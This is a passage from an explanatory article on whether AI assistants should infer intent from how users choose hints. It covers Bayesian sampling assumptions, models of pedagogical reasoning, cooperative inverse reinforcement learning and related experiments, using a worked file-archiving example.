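# Whether AI Assistants Should Reason About Why a User Chose to Give a Hint

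## Why does it matter how a hint was chosen?

People tell an AI assistant what they want partly through instructions and partly through hints. A hint is any evidence that a user selects and offers, such as an example, a demonstration, a correction, a fact or a suggestion. Most hints fit several conclusions. The assistant may be able to narrow these down by considering why the user chose this hint rather than another, because people who want to be understood don't usually pick examples at random. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how learners reason this way about their teachers, and computer scientists have adapted the models to machines that learn from people. However, an assistant that assumes every hint was carefully chosen will draw overly strong conclusions when a user gives one without much thought.

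Suppose a user has a folder of twenty files. Ten are PDFs (five invoices and five reports), and the other ten are photographs and spreadsheets. The user points to one of the invoices and says it belongs in the archive, and the assistant has to decide which of the other nineteen files to archive. In this example the user can have only two rules in mind, and the invoice fits both: archive only the invoices ("invoices only") or archive every PDF ("all PDFs").

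### One invoice, two answers

Probability theory has a standard method for this kind of problem. The assistant starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each rule before the user points at anything. Here that is 1/2 for each. It also needs a *likelihood* for each rule, which is the probability that the user would have given this very hint if that rule were the right one. The *posterior* is the probability of each rule after the hint. Bayes' rule connects them:

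P(rule | hint) = P(hint | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(hint)

The last term, P(hint), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the rules, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Equal priors simplify the calculation because the posteriors are then proportional to the likelihoods. Rosenthal (2008) states this principle in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*.

So the answer turns on the likelihoods, and those depend on how the user came to pick the file. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out two simple possibilities. Under *weak sampling*, the user picks a file at random from the whole folder, paying no attention to the rule, and then labels it correctly as belonging or not belonging. The chance of landing on this particular invoice is 1/20 if the rule is "invoices only" and 1/20 if it is "all PDFs". The two rules stay at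 1/2 each. The assistant has learned that this invoice goes in the archive, which both rules already implied. (A random pick could have been more useful. If the user had landed on a report, the label would have settled the matter, since the rules disagree about reports.)

Under *strong sampling*, the user picks at random from the files that fit the rule. If the rule is "invoices only", five files fit, and the chance of picking this one is 1/5. If the rule is "all PDFs", ten files fit, and the chance is 1/10. This pick is twice as likely under "invoices only", so the probability of that rule rises to 2/3 and the probability of "all PDFs" falls to 1/3.

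The user pointed to the same file and said the same words in both cases. The only difference is what the assistant assumed about how the user selected the example. *Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023) calls this a sampling assumption.

The gap grows as hints accumulate. Navarro, Dry and Lee give the general result for two rules that both fit the evidence in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Weak sampling leaves the odds between the rules unchanged, while under strong sampling each hint multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller rule by the ratio of the larger rule's size to the smaller's. "All PDFs" covers twice as many files as "invoices only", so each further invoice doubles the odds in favour of "invoices only", provided that each pick is drawn at random from all the files that fit, with repeats allowed. The probability of "invoices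 only" is 4/5 after two invoices and 8/9 after three. If reports were just as welcome, it would be odd for none to turn up. An assistant that assumes weak sampling doesn't draw this inference, and stays at 1/2 however many invoices it receives.

A learner cannot avoid making a sampling assumption. Navarro and colleagues argue that any learner needs some theory, if only an implicit one, of how its data arose. A program that rules out the rules a hint contradicts and leaves the others in their old proportions has in effect adopted weak sampling, even if its designers never thought about it.

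A learner can also assume a mixture of strong and weak sampling. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone learning how much alcohol beer contains from four glasses: two of the same Australian lager, another Australian lager and an Australian pale ale, all at about 4.5%. Someone who treated these as four independent draws from the world's beers would be far too confident that every beer is close to 4.5%, and would be shocked by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Their model therefore assigns a probability θ that any given example is strongly sampled, and otherwise treats it as weakly sampled. With θ at 1/2, the probability of "invoices only" after the single invoice becomes 5/8. In Navarro and colleagues' two experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed a mixture of the two kinds of sampling, and individuals differed widely in how much weight they gave each.

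### A game show with the same numbers

Many people resist the idea that identical evidence can support different conclusions, but the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, shows that it can. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and must open a different door without revealing it, opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host was equally likely to open door 2 or door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, and you win with probability 2/3 by switching. If the host had instead chosen between doors 2 and 3 at random and happened not to reveal the car, you would win with probability 1/2 by switching.

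Rosenthal then changes the problem so that the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens door 3, which happens not to hide the car. You still see door 3 open and the other two closed, but the fall was equally likely to reveal no car whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. Each of those doors therefore has a 1/2 probability of hiding the car.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis trace the usual mistake in the Monty Hall problem to a sensible-sounding procedure of eliminating the hypotheses the evidence rules out and dividing the probability among the rest in their old proportions. This works if the host reveals a losing door by accident, but not if he knows where the prize is and avoids it. They recommend instead asking how likely the evidence would have been under each remaining hypothesis.

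Knowing that the host chose deliberately is not enough either. Rosenthal also imagines a tired host who always opens the lowest-numbered door allowed. If that host opens door 3, door 2 must have been off limits, so the car must be behind door 2. Similarly, suppose the user in the archive example knows the rule but goes down an alphabetical list, where the invoices come before the reports, and points to the first file that fits. The user would point to the same invoice under either rule, so the probabilities go back to 1/2.

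| How the user picked the invoice | Likelihood under "invoices only" | Likelihood under "all PDFs" | Posterior of "invoices only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole folder (weak sampling) | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| Even mixture of weak and strong sampling | 1/8 | 3/40 | 5/8 |
| At random from the files that fit (strong sampling) | 1/5 | 1/10 | 2/3 |
| First file that fits, in alphabetical order | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

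Even infants respond to how examples are chosen. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed infants of about fifteen months a box with twelve yellow balls and four blue ones. An experimenter took out three blue balls one at a time, squeezed each so that it squeaked, and then handed the infant a yellow ball. In the two groups that saw this, 33% and 38% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball. For another group, the experimenter turned the box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out, then made them squeak in the same way. In that group, 76% squeezed the yellow ball. Drawing three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box is unlikely to happen by chance, so an experimenter who does it seems to be choosing them, perhaps because only blue balls squeak. That explanation doesn't apply when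 the balls fall out of a shaken box, because the experimenter didn't pick them. The groups were small, with fifteen to seventeen infants each.

The effect in adults looks real but moderate. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which people learned an invented word from three labelled objects. In one condition a teacher who knew the word picked the objects, and in the other the learners saw one example and guessed two more. Both groups ended up with three objects of the same narrow kind, but people tended to give the word a narrower meaning when the teacher had picked the objects. Only two of the five repetitions found a statistically significant difference, though all five differences were in the same direction. When Lewis and Frank pooled their results with the original studies, the effect size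 was 0.53 (Cohen's d), about a third of the 1.49 that Xu and Tenenbaum had found in adults. A user accustomed to human listeners might therefore expect an assistant to infer something from the choice of example, but perhaps not as much as the pure strong-sampling model would.

### If the user was trying to teach

Weak and strong sampling both involve a random draw. Shafto and colleagues point out that neither describes a teacher, who will prefer some true examples to others, above all those that rule out rival hypotheses. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching someone the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally correct, and a random draw with replacement would be equally likely to produce either. But a newcomer who saw the first set would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2", so a sensible teacher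 shows the second.

In the archive example, a user who wants all PDFs archived, and wants the assistant to learn this from one example, could show an invoice or a report. They would more likely show a report, because it rules out "invoices only", while an invoice fits both rules. A user who wants only invoices archived can only show an invoice as an example of what belongs. This user showed an invoice, which is therefore stronger evidence for "invoices only" if it comes from a teacher than if it was drawn at random from the files that fit, so the posterior should be above 2/3. How far above depends on what the teacher expects the learner to conclude, which in turn depends on what the learner expects of the teacher.

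This inference relies on the user not giving a particular hint, so it is valid only if the user could have given it. If the reports were in a subfolder the user had not opened, the assistant can infer nothing from the user not mentioning them.

### Four users and three questions

The person pointing to the invoice could be any of four kinds of user. A *literal user* acts on a goal, or gives any hint that fits it, without choosing the action or hint for what it will teach. A *teaching user* chooses the hint that will best lead the assistant to the right conclusion. A *mistaken user* means to help but has a false belief about the facts or about how the assistant will interpret the hint. A *misleading user* chooses hints to lead the assistant to a wrong conclusion. This user can mislead without saying anything untrue, for instance by pointing to an invoice when the correct rule is "all PDFs".

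A literal user can still be a good source of information. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, describe a box with two buttons and a light that comes on when someone presses both buttons together. The light might need only the left button, only the right, or both. If the person was pressing buttons at random, each explanation has a probability of 1/3. If the person knows the box and just wants the light on, the probability that it needs both rises to 1/2. This is because someone who needed only one button could have pressed it alone or pressed both, and choosing evenly would have pressed both half the time, while someone who needed both would have pressed both every time. This inference doesn't require the person to be teaching anyone or to know that anyone is watching.

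The four users are easier to tell apart if we ask separately what the user wants, what the user believes, and why the user said this. People often confuse these questions, but a story from Shafto and colleagues shows how they differ. You are in Paris, far from your own neighbourhood, looking for the best coffee in the city. An obvious tourist goes into one café, buys a coffee and looks down at the cup. Véronique, who lives near you, does the same at a second café. Madeleine, another neighbour, does it at a third, but she sees you and nods at her coffee. The tourist wants coffee and probably has no idea where to find a good one. Véronique may well know, but she may also have been in a hurry and wanted any coffee. Madeleine nodded to change what you believe, which makes her café the most likely of the three to have good coffee, though she may have terrible taste.

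Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A user who wants all PDFs archived may mistakenly believe that the folder's only PDFs are invoices, and point to an invoice in good faith as an example of a PDF. An assistant that identified the motive correctly, but assumed that a helpful user must also know what is in the folder, would leave the folder's reports unarchived. Knowing that a statement is false also does not reveal the speaker's motive. Alister and colleagues note that a person who wrongly calls a mushroom safe to eat may be misinformed or may be a murderer. A listener who finds out which it was will treat the speaker's next piece of advice very differently. And a user who does want only invoices archived may have pointed to one because it was already open on the screen. An assistant that concludes "invoices only" because the user did not point to a report would be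 right only by luck, and the same reasoning would fail when the next user has an invoice open but wants every PDF archived.

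## How does a learner work back from a helpful teacher's choice?

A teacher's choice of hint depends on what the learner will conclude, and the learner's conclusion depends on how the teacher chooses. Shafto and colleagues express this mutual dependence as two equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner.

### Two equations that define each other

Write d for a hint and h for a rule. The teacher knows the right rule and chooses among the hints that fit it:

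P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_teacher(d | h) is the probability that a teacher with rule h in mind gives hint d. P_learner(h | d) is the probability that the learner would assign to h after seeing d. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The actual probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every hint that fits the rule and dividing each result by their total.

The exponent α is the *helpfulness parameter*, which sets how strongly the teacher favours informative hints. When α is 0, every hint that fits the rule gets the same weight, so the teacher picks among them at random. When α is 1, the teacher picks each hint in proportion to the belief it would produce. A hint that would leave the learner 90% sure of the right rule is then three times as likely as one that would leave the learner 30% sure. As α grows, the teacher concentrates on the best hint and in the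 limit never gives a worse one. (A negative α describes someone who prefers misleading hints, which a later section covers.)

Shafto and colleagues point out that a very large α, meaning a strong preference for the best hint, is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks. A smaller α is safer when the teacher may slightly misunderstand the learner. Their paper uses an α of 1 throughout.

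The learner applies Bayes' rule, with the teacher's probabilities as the likelihoods:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior probability of the rule, and the sum Σ runs over every rule h′ that the learner considers.

Each equation contains the quantity that the other defines, so neither can be solved on its own. One way to solve them is to start with a guess about the teacher, work out what the learner would believe, work out what a teacher facing that learner would do, and keep alternating until the values stop changing. Shafto and colleagues start from a teacher who picks at random. They present the equations as describing the result of the reasoning, and leave open whether people go through these steps.

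The starting guess matters because the equations can have several solutions. Suppose the user can point only to invoice A or invoice B, and both fit the rules "invoices only" and "all PDFs". The user and the learner could treat A as the sign for "invoices only" and B as the sign for "all PDFs", or the reverse, and either arrangement would satisfy the equations. A learner who starts by assuming the user picks at random has no reason to favour either arrangement, so the probability of each rule stays at 1/2.

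### The archive, one round at a time

In the full folder, with equal priors and α at 1, the learner starts by assuming a literal user who points at random to a file that fits. After seeing an invoice, it therefore gives "invoices only" a probability of 2/3. If the user had pointed to a report instead, the learner would have been certain of "all PDFs".

Suppose a teacher wants all PDFs archived and expects to face this learner. An invoice would leave the learner with a belief of 1/3 in the right rule, and a report would leave it with a belief of 1. The folder holds equal numbers of each, so the teacher shows an invoice with probability 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1), which is 1/4. A teacher who wants only invoices archived can show only invoices. A learner who expects teachers to choose examples this way therefore treats an invoice as four times as likely under "invoices only", and its belief in that rule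 rises to 4/5.

The teacher can anticipate this learner as well. An invoice would now leave the learner with a belief of only 1/5 in "all PDFs", so a teacher who wants all PDFs archived shows an invoice with probability 1/6, and the learner's belief in "invoices only" after seeing one rises to 6/7. Each further round adds two to the odds on "invoices only", which go from 2:1 to 4:1, 6:1 and then 8:1.

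| Rounds of teaching that the learner assumes | Chance that a user who wants all PDFs shows an invoice | Learner's probability of "invoices only" after an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None (literal user) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Two | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Three | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| Without end | tends to 0 | tends to 1 |

In the limit, an invoice always means "invoices only" and a report always means "all PDFs". The two parties have settled on a code that neither stated. An invoice is still a correct example of a PDF, and it has the narrower meaning only because each party expects the other to reason this way.

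Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, work through the same pattern of two rules and two kinds of hint, but start from a learner who finds the ambiguous hint uninformative. The probability this learner gives to one of the rules after that hint rises from 1/2 to 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, and the learner approaches the same code. They also propose measuring success by the average probability that the learner ends up with the rule the teacher meant. In the archive, this is 2/3 when a literal user meets a learner who expects a literal user. It rises to 4/5 after one round of teaching and to 1 in the limit.

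The recursion doesn't always produce a perfect code. Yang and colleagues prove that, when there are as many kinds of hint as rules, it does so only if there is exactly one way to give every rule its own fitting hint. The archive qualifies because "invoices only" can take only the invoice, which leaves the report for "all PDFs". In the earlier example, invoices A and B could be paired with the two rules in two ways, so the learner there never gets beyond 1/2.

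Computer scientists who study teaching have long tried to rule out "coding tricks", such as an agreement between teacher and learner that the third example on some list always stands for the third concept. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, argue that assuming cooperation is not such a trick, because it is a general strategy that teacher and learner can adopt separately, whatever the concepts are. Suppose that a rule fixes some of the digits in a four-digit string of zeros and ones, and a teacher gives 0100 and 0111 as examples that fit. Most people would guess that the string has to begin with 01, since a helpful teacher would have varied the first two digits if they didn't matter. Two examples are enough to teach any such rule, however long the strings are. If the examples had to eliminate every alternative by logic alone, some rules about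 four-digit strings would take sixteen.

### What makes an example good for teaching

In the even-numbers case from Ho and colleagues, a sensible teacher shows 2, 18, 202 rather than 2, 2, 2, and we can use the equations to calculate how strong that preference should be. Suppose a learner considers two rules, "only the number 2" and "even numbers up to 202", and initially thinks they are equally likely. A learner who expects random draws would give "even numbers" a probability of about one in a million after 2, 2, 2, because three random draws from 101 even numbers would almost never all be 2. After 2, 18, 202, the learner would be certain of "even numbers". A teacher with α at 1 would therefore prefer 2, 18, 202 by about a million to one.

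How useful an example is depends on which rival rules the learner is considering. The 202 rules out "numbers below a hundred", and the 18 rules out "powers of two". None of the three numbers rules out "numbers ending in 2 or 8".

Children seem to understand part of this. In an experiment by Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman that Shafto and colleagues discuss, six-year-olds teaching someone a fact about dogs tended to choose a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie as examples rather than three dalmatians.

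### Testing the model on people

Shafto and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different kind of concept. In the first, people played the *rectangle game*. The teacher has a rectangle in mind on a square board and picks points on the board to show the learner. Each point has a green circle if it lies inside the rectangle and a red cross if it lies outside. The learner sees only these labelled points and has to draw the rectangle. The labels are always true, so the teacher can help only by choosing where to put the points.

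Two points inside the rectangle work best in opposite corners. A learner who expects corners draws the tightest rectangle around the two points, which gives the teacher a reason to use the corners. A point outside works best just beyond an edge, where it rules out the most rectangles larger than the true one. A learner who couldn't assume any help would need six particular points to be certain of the rectangle, two inside to mark its extent and four outside to mark its edges.

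Seventy-three students took part, none with a partner present. Eighteen taught first and then learned from points they were told a teacher had chosen. Another 26 only learned from such points, and 29 learned without a teacher, choosing two points themselves and seeing the labels. The teachers behaved much as the model predicts. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners, and 97% of their outside points fell in the band closest to the rectangle. Given two inside points, learners in both teacher groups tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, while people who had picked their own points did not. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the people who had taught first put the inside point in a corner more often than chance.

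The second experiment addresses a weakness in this comparison, which is that the group without a teacher also saw different points. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 "widgets", cards with a line whose length varied around an average of 14.5 mm, and chose three to teach someone the range of lengths. Random picking would mostly yield three medium lines, but nearly half of the students chose one short, one medium and one long, as the model predicts. Then 84 other people each saw three widgets and judged whether new lines were widgets too. Some saw a set that a teacher had chosen, and others saw a random set. Within each group, the experimenters told half the people that a teacher had picked the cards and the other half that the cards were picked at random. People who were told that a teacher had picked the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever set they saw. Strong sampling can't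 explain this difference, because every card was a true widget whichever explanation people were given.

In the third experiment, 86 students learned about causal systems of three parts, in which switching on one part could switch on others. In a *chain*, the first part sets off the second and the second sets off the third. In a *common cause*, one part sets off both of the others, and in a *common effect*, either of two parts sets off the third. Thirty of the students then chose two parts to switch on as a demonstration for a learner. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 for the chain, 0.97 for the common cause and 0.96 for the common effect. These correlations are impressive given that the researchers did not tune α, though each covers only six possible pairs of demonstrations.

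The learners in that experiment had to interpret ambiguous demonstrations. Suppose a teacher switches on the same part twice and everything comes on both times. This fits both a common cause and a chain. A teacher with a chain in mind would have done better to switch on the middle part the second time, so the repetition suggests a common cause. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the demonstrations favoured the common cause more than people who thought someone was just trying to work out the system. The difference was clear for those who had taught first and borderline for those who had not (p = 0.054).

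In the first and third experiments, people who had taught first matched the model more closely when they were learners. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these participants remembered which examples they had used as teachers and didn't have to work through the recursive reasoning from scratch. If so, people may approximate the model's answers from experience, and a user who has never had to teach an assistant may not follow the model very closely when giving a hint.

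### The same reasoning in conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in the 1970s that listeners understand more than the literal content of a sentence because they assume that speakers are cooperative, which includes being as informative as the occasion requires. The *rational speech act* model, developed by Noah Goodman, Michael Frank and others, expresses this idea mathematically. In it, a listener reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a listener who takes words literally. Suppose a speaker who can see all three apples on a table says that some are red. This is literally true even if all three are red, but a helpful speaker would then have said "all", so the listener concludes that at least one isn't. "Some" corresponds to the invoice, and "all" to the report. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the teaching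 model and the rational speech act model are versions of the same calculation. They differ mainly in the value of α and in how many rounds they run. The teaching model continues until the numbers settle, while the rational speech act model usually stops after one or two rounds.

### What the two parties have to share

The equations use a single list of rules for both teacher and learner. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the lists differ. In the task, a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it. Twenty adults who knew this rule created examples to teach it to newcomers. On average, they gave 8.2 examples each and rated their confidence that a newcomer would learn the rule at 6.05 out of 7. Ten newcomers then studied each teacher's examples. Only half of the 200 newcomers made at most one mistake when judging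 which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would light the machine.

The teachers' examples were good, but only for telling apart the rules that the teachers had imagined. Forty-five of the newcomers had considered the wrong kind of rule, such as that the blocks had to spell an English word or stand a certain distance apart. When Aboody and colleagues gave the examples to a simulated learner that considered just 30 simple rules, it became at least 95% sure of the right rule with 15 of the 20 teachers. With 120 rules to consider, it found the right one with only five. In a second experiment, newcomers did better with the same examples if they first saw two similar machines that worked by particular blocks. Assuming a helpful teacher made less difference than the list of rules did, since the simulated learner with the short list still reached 95% with 13 of the 20 teachers without that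 assumption.

An assistant can easily consider more possible rules than its user does. Suppose it adds a third rule to the archive example, "archive this one file", and considers all three equally likely. If it assumes a literal user, the single invoice gives the new rule a probability of 10/13, and "invoices only" falls to 2/13. A user who had never thought of the new rule would have had no reason to choose a hint that ruled it out.

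People can also share expectations that the model leaves out. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of coloured beads by making a single ten-bead necklace containing all three. The teaching model described these necklaces better than random choice among the valid ones did. In a second experiment, 295 learners recovered more patterns from the model's necklaces than from random ones, and the most from necklaces made by people. The human teachers tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, apparently expecting learners to read a necklace like a line of text. On average, the learners found about one pattern in three, slightly fewer than a simulated learner that assumed the necklace was chosen at random. The study therefore supports the model's account of teachers more than its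 account of learners.

The learner's conclusion also weakens if the user may have had no reports to show. If the assistant thinks it equally likely that the user could see the whole folder or only the invoices, one round of teaching gives "invoices only" a probability of 8/13, lower than the 2/3 it would have with a literal user who could see the whole folder.

Both equations also assume that the teacher knows the right rule. This is often reasonable when the rule concerns what the user wants, but less so when the hint concerns a fact about the world. If the user is mistaken, the learner's calculation at best recovers what the user believes.

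Small errors about the other party need not ruin communication. Wang and colleagues prove that small changes in the priors, or in the starting judgments of how well hints fit rules, produce only small changes in the final code, although a large α magnifies these changes. But allowing for even a small chance of a mistaken hint can keep the assistant from becoming certain. Suppose the assistant allows that a user who wants only invoices might point to a report by mistake, and starts by giving this a hundredth of the weight of pointing to an invoice. With α at 1, the recursion then levels off at 10/11 instead of approaching 1.

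The number of rounds is harder to establish. In the archive, a single round with α at 3 takes the learner to 28/29, the same result as thirteen rounds with α at 1. A user's choices may therefore not reveal whether the user reasons deeply or just has a strong preference for clear hints. Wang and colleagues found in simulations that full recursion was more robust to mismatched assumptions than a single round, but in those comparisons both parties reasoned to the same depth.

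Suppose instead that the user stops after one round with α at 1, while the assistant continues to the limit. A user who wants all PDFs archived will still show an invoice one time in four. If the two rules are equally common, one in five invoices will come from a user who wants all PDFs archived, and the assistant will be wrongly certain that this user wants only invoices. An assistant that stops too early makes a milder mistake. It remains only 2/3 sure of the rule even when the user has followed the code perfectly, but it can still ask.

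## What does an AI system gain by assuming that the user is teaching?

People behave differently when they are showing someone a task than when they are just doing it. Someone cooking a chicken washes their hands after touching the raw meat and carries on. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a cook who is teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees the hand-washing, because it signals that raw meat shouldn't touch other food.

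A machine that learns from demonstrations could benefit in two ways when the person giving them is teaching. The demonstration may contain more information, and the machine may draw stronger conclusions from it by assuming that the person is teaching. Only the second benefit depends on what the machine assumes, and some of the best-known results combine the two.

### Doing and showing

Ho and colleagues had people move across a small grid of coloured tiles on a screen, a test environment that computer scientists call a *gridworld*. People earned points for reaching a yellow tile. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and people lost two points for stepping on a dangerous one. There were therefore eight possible sets of rewards, and nobody could tell which set applied by looking at the tiles.

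The 58 participants first practised with all eight sets. The researchers then told them which colours were safe in each round and gave them one of two instructions. The "Do" group played only for points. The "Show" group also played for points, but they knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their bonus.

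The Do group took efficient routes to the goal. The Show group went out of their way to step on several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The two groups still earned about the same number of points because safe tiles carried no penalty.

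In a simplified case, an assistant watches a user demonstrate one of two equally short routes to a goal, one over white tiles and one over orange, where orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A literal user avoids orange if it is dangerous and picks either route at random if it is safe. Seeing the orange route therefore proves that orange is safe, while seeing the white route makes it 2/3 likely that orange is dangerous. A teaching user with α at 1 who knows that orange is safe takes the orange route three times in four. An assistant that expects this and sees the white route concludes that orange is 4/5 likely to be dangerous. The numbers are the same as in the archive example, with the white route in place of the invoice.

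Suppose the assistant has to guess and always picks the more likely answer. It is right 3/4 of the time with a literal user and 7/8 of the time with a teaching user. Assuming that the user is teaching doesn't change its accuracy, because it makes the same guess either way. The assumption changes only its confidence, which would matter if it were deciding whether to ask the user a question.

Ho and colleagues also found a gain that didn't require the learner to assume teaching. They gave both groups' demonstrations to a standard *inverse reinforcement learning* algorithm, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The algorithm treated everyone as simply doing the task, but it still recovered the tiles' values more accurately from the Show group's demonstrations. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan later reanalysed these data to see what happens when the learner's assumption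 is wrong, which the next section covers.

People also made an effort to show things they didn't need to show. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 people had to reach one of three goals, so the end of each route revealed the goal. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the Show group took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 in the Do group.

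### A game with a shared payoff

In the tile game, the bonus gave people a reason to teach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* in 2016 to describe situations where people have such a reason without being paid. In this two-player game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot will be more useful once it knows too, so the human may do better by using a move to inform it. But in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches, and the human acts as if the robot had nothing to learn.

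*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example set in a kitchen. A sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread. Tomato soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. On each turn, the human and the robot can each add one unit or do nothing, and the human can't tell the robot which meal to make. The robot starts by adding meat, which both meals need. A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty might add bread in either case, leaving the robot to guess which meal to make.

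In the best joint strategy, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. The robot can infer from this seemingly wasted turn that the human doesn't want soup. On the next turn, the human and the robot each add a unit of bread, which finishes the sandwich.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, express this kind of reasoning in two equations. "Pragmatic" is their word for a robot that assumes the human is teaching. In simplified form, the equations are:

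P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal))

P_new(goal) ∝ P(action | goal) × P_old(goal)

Q is the best total payoff the pair can expect if the human takes that action, counting everything the robot will do afterwards. β measures how reliably the human picks the best action. When β is 0, the human acts at random, and as β grows, the human comes closer to always picking the best action. The second equation is Bayes' rule, which the robot uses to update its beliefs about the goal.

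The two equations depend on each other, as they do for the teacher and the learner, because Q depends on what the robot will believe. But unlike the teacher, whose goal is to be understood, the human in this game teaches only as much as helps to get the meal made.

Fisac and colleagues tested this with computer models of humans in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. With β at 5, a human who taught and a robot that expected teaching made the right meal 97% of the time. When the human ignored the robot's uncertainty and the robot expected that, they succeeded only 46% of the time. When the human never made mistakes, the figures were 100% and 71%. With β at 1, they were 29% and 24%, so teaching helped little when the human's choices were mostly random.

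This comparison changes both the human and the robot, so we can't use it to measure how much the robot's assumption contributed. Malik and colleagues tested the combinations separately, again with simulated humans and four recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right meal when the robot expected a human who never made mistakes.

| Simulated human | Robot assumes teaching | Robot assumes no teaching |
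|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never makes mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, sometimes makes mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, never makes mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Doesn't teach, sometimes makes mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Almost all the gain here comes from the human's teaching, as in the two-route example. But the robot's assumption did matter when the robot also allowed for human mistakes. When the human taught and made no mistakes, this robot succeeded every time if it assumed teaching and 75% of the time if it didn't. A robot that expects mistakes but not teaching may be too quick to dismiss a deliberate signal as a mistake.

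Assuming that the user is teaching can also help a robot correct a wrong first guess. In one scenario from Fisac and colleagues, the robot initially thinks the human wants salad, but the human wants soup. On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes teaching reasons that a human who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that doesn't assume teaching fails to make the soup, even though the human makes the same moves.

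Something similar happens with the two routes if the assistant starts only 30% sure that orange is dangerous. After seeing the white route, an assistant that expects a literal user is 46% sure, while an assistant that expects one round of teaching is 55% sure, so only the second guesses that orange is dangerous.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which twelve people cooked on a screen with a "student" robot that expected them to teach it and an "observer" robot that didn't. Participants knew which was which. The student robot was only marginally better overall (p = 0.08). It was clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but each person faced that problem just once with each robot.

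Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student robot. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, which suggests that the improvement came from the robot's assumption. This evidence is weak because people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately.

### Teaching a pattern with example strings

Users can also teach by giving a list of examples. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) studied how people do this with *regular expressions*, formulas that describe patterns in text. They asked 39 people recruited online to help teach a friend four patterns, such as "exactly five digits" or "ends in the letter s". Each person wrote strings of characters and labelled whether each one matched the pattern.

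The lists did not look like random samples. People often wrote a string that matched and then changed it slightly so that it no longer matched, as with 12345 followed by 1234A. Ouyang and Frank sorted each list into clusters of strings that were within about two edits of each other. The lists averaged 3.27 clusters, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Most clusters began with a string that matched.

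Teachers in the rectangle game, by contrast, did not put their outside points close to their inside points. Teaching a more complex concept may therefore call for a different kind of example, and a model of teaching that fits one task may need changes to fit another.

Ouyang and Frank then gave the lists to two simulated learners. One assumed weak sampling, and the other assumed that a teacher had chosen the list to help the first learner. The second learner picked up people's habits by treating the lists people had actually written as the options open to a teacher, rather than by looking for clusters directly.

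In the most favourable case, the probability of the right pattern was 0.25 for the first learner and 0.8 for the second. When α was 1, the two did equally well, but Ouyang and Frank suggest that real teachers may favour informative examples more strongly than an α of 1 implies. The test was easy because the learners only had to choose between the right pattern and two similar ones each time.

### Writing programs from a few examples

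Software that writes a program from a user's examples faces the same problem with far more possible answers. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned from a single example to turn "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman". It took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

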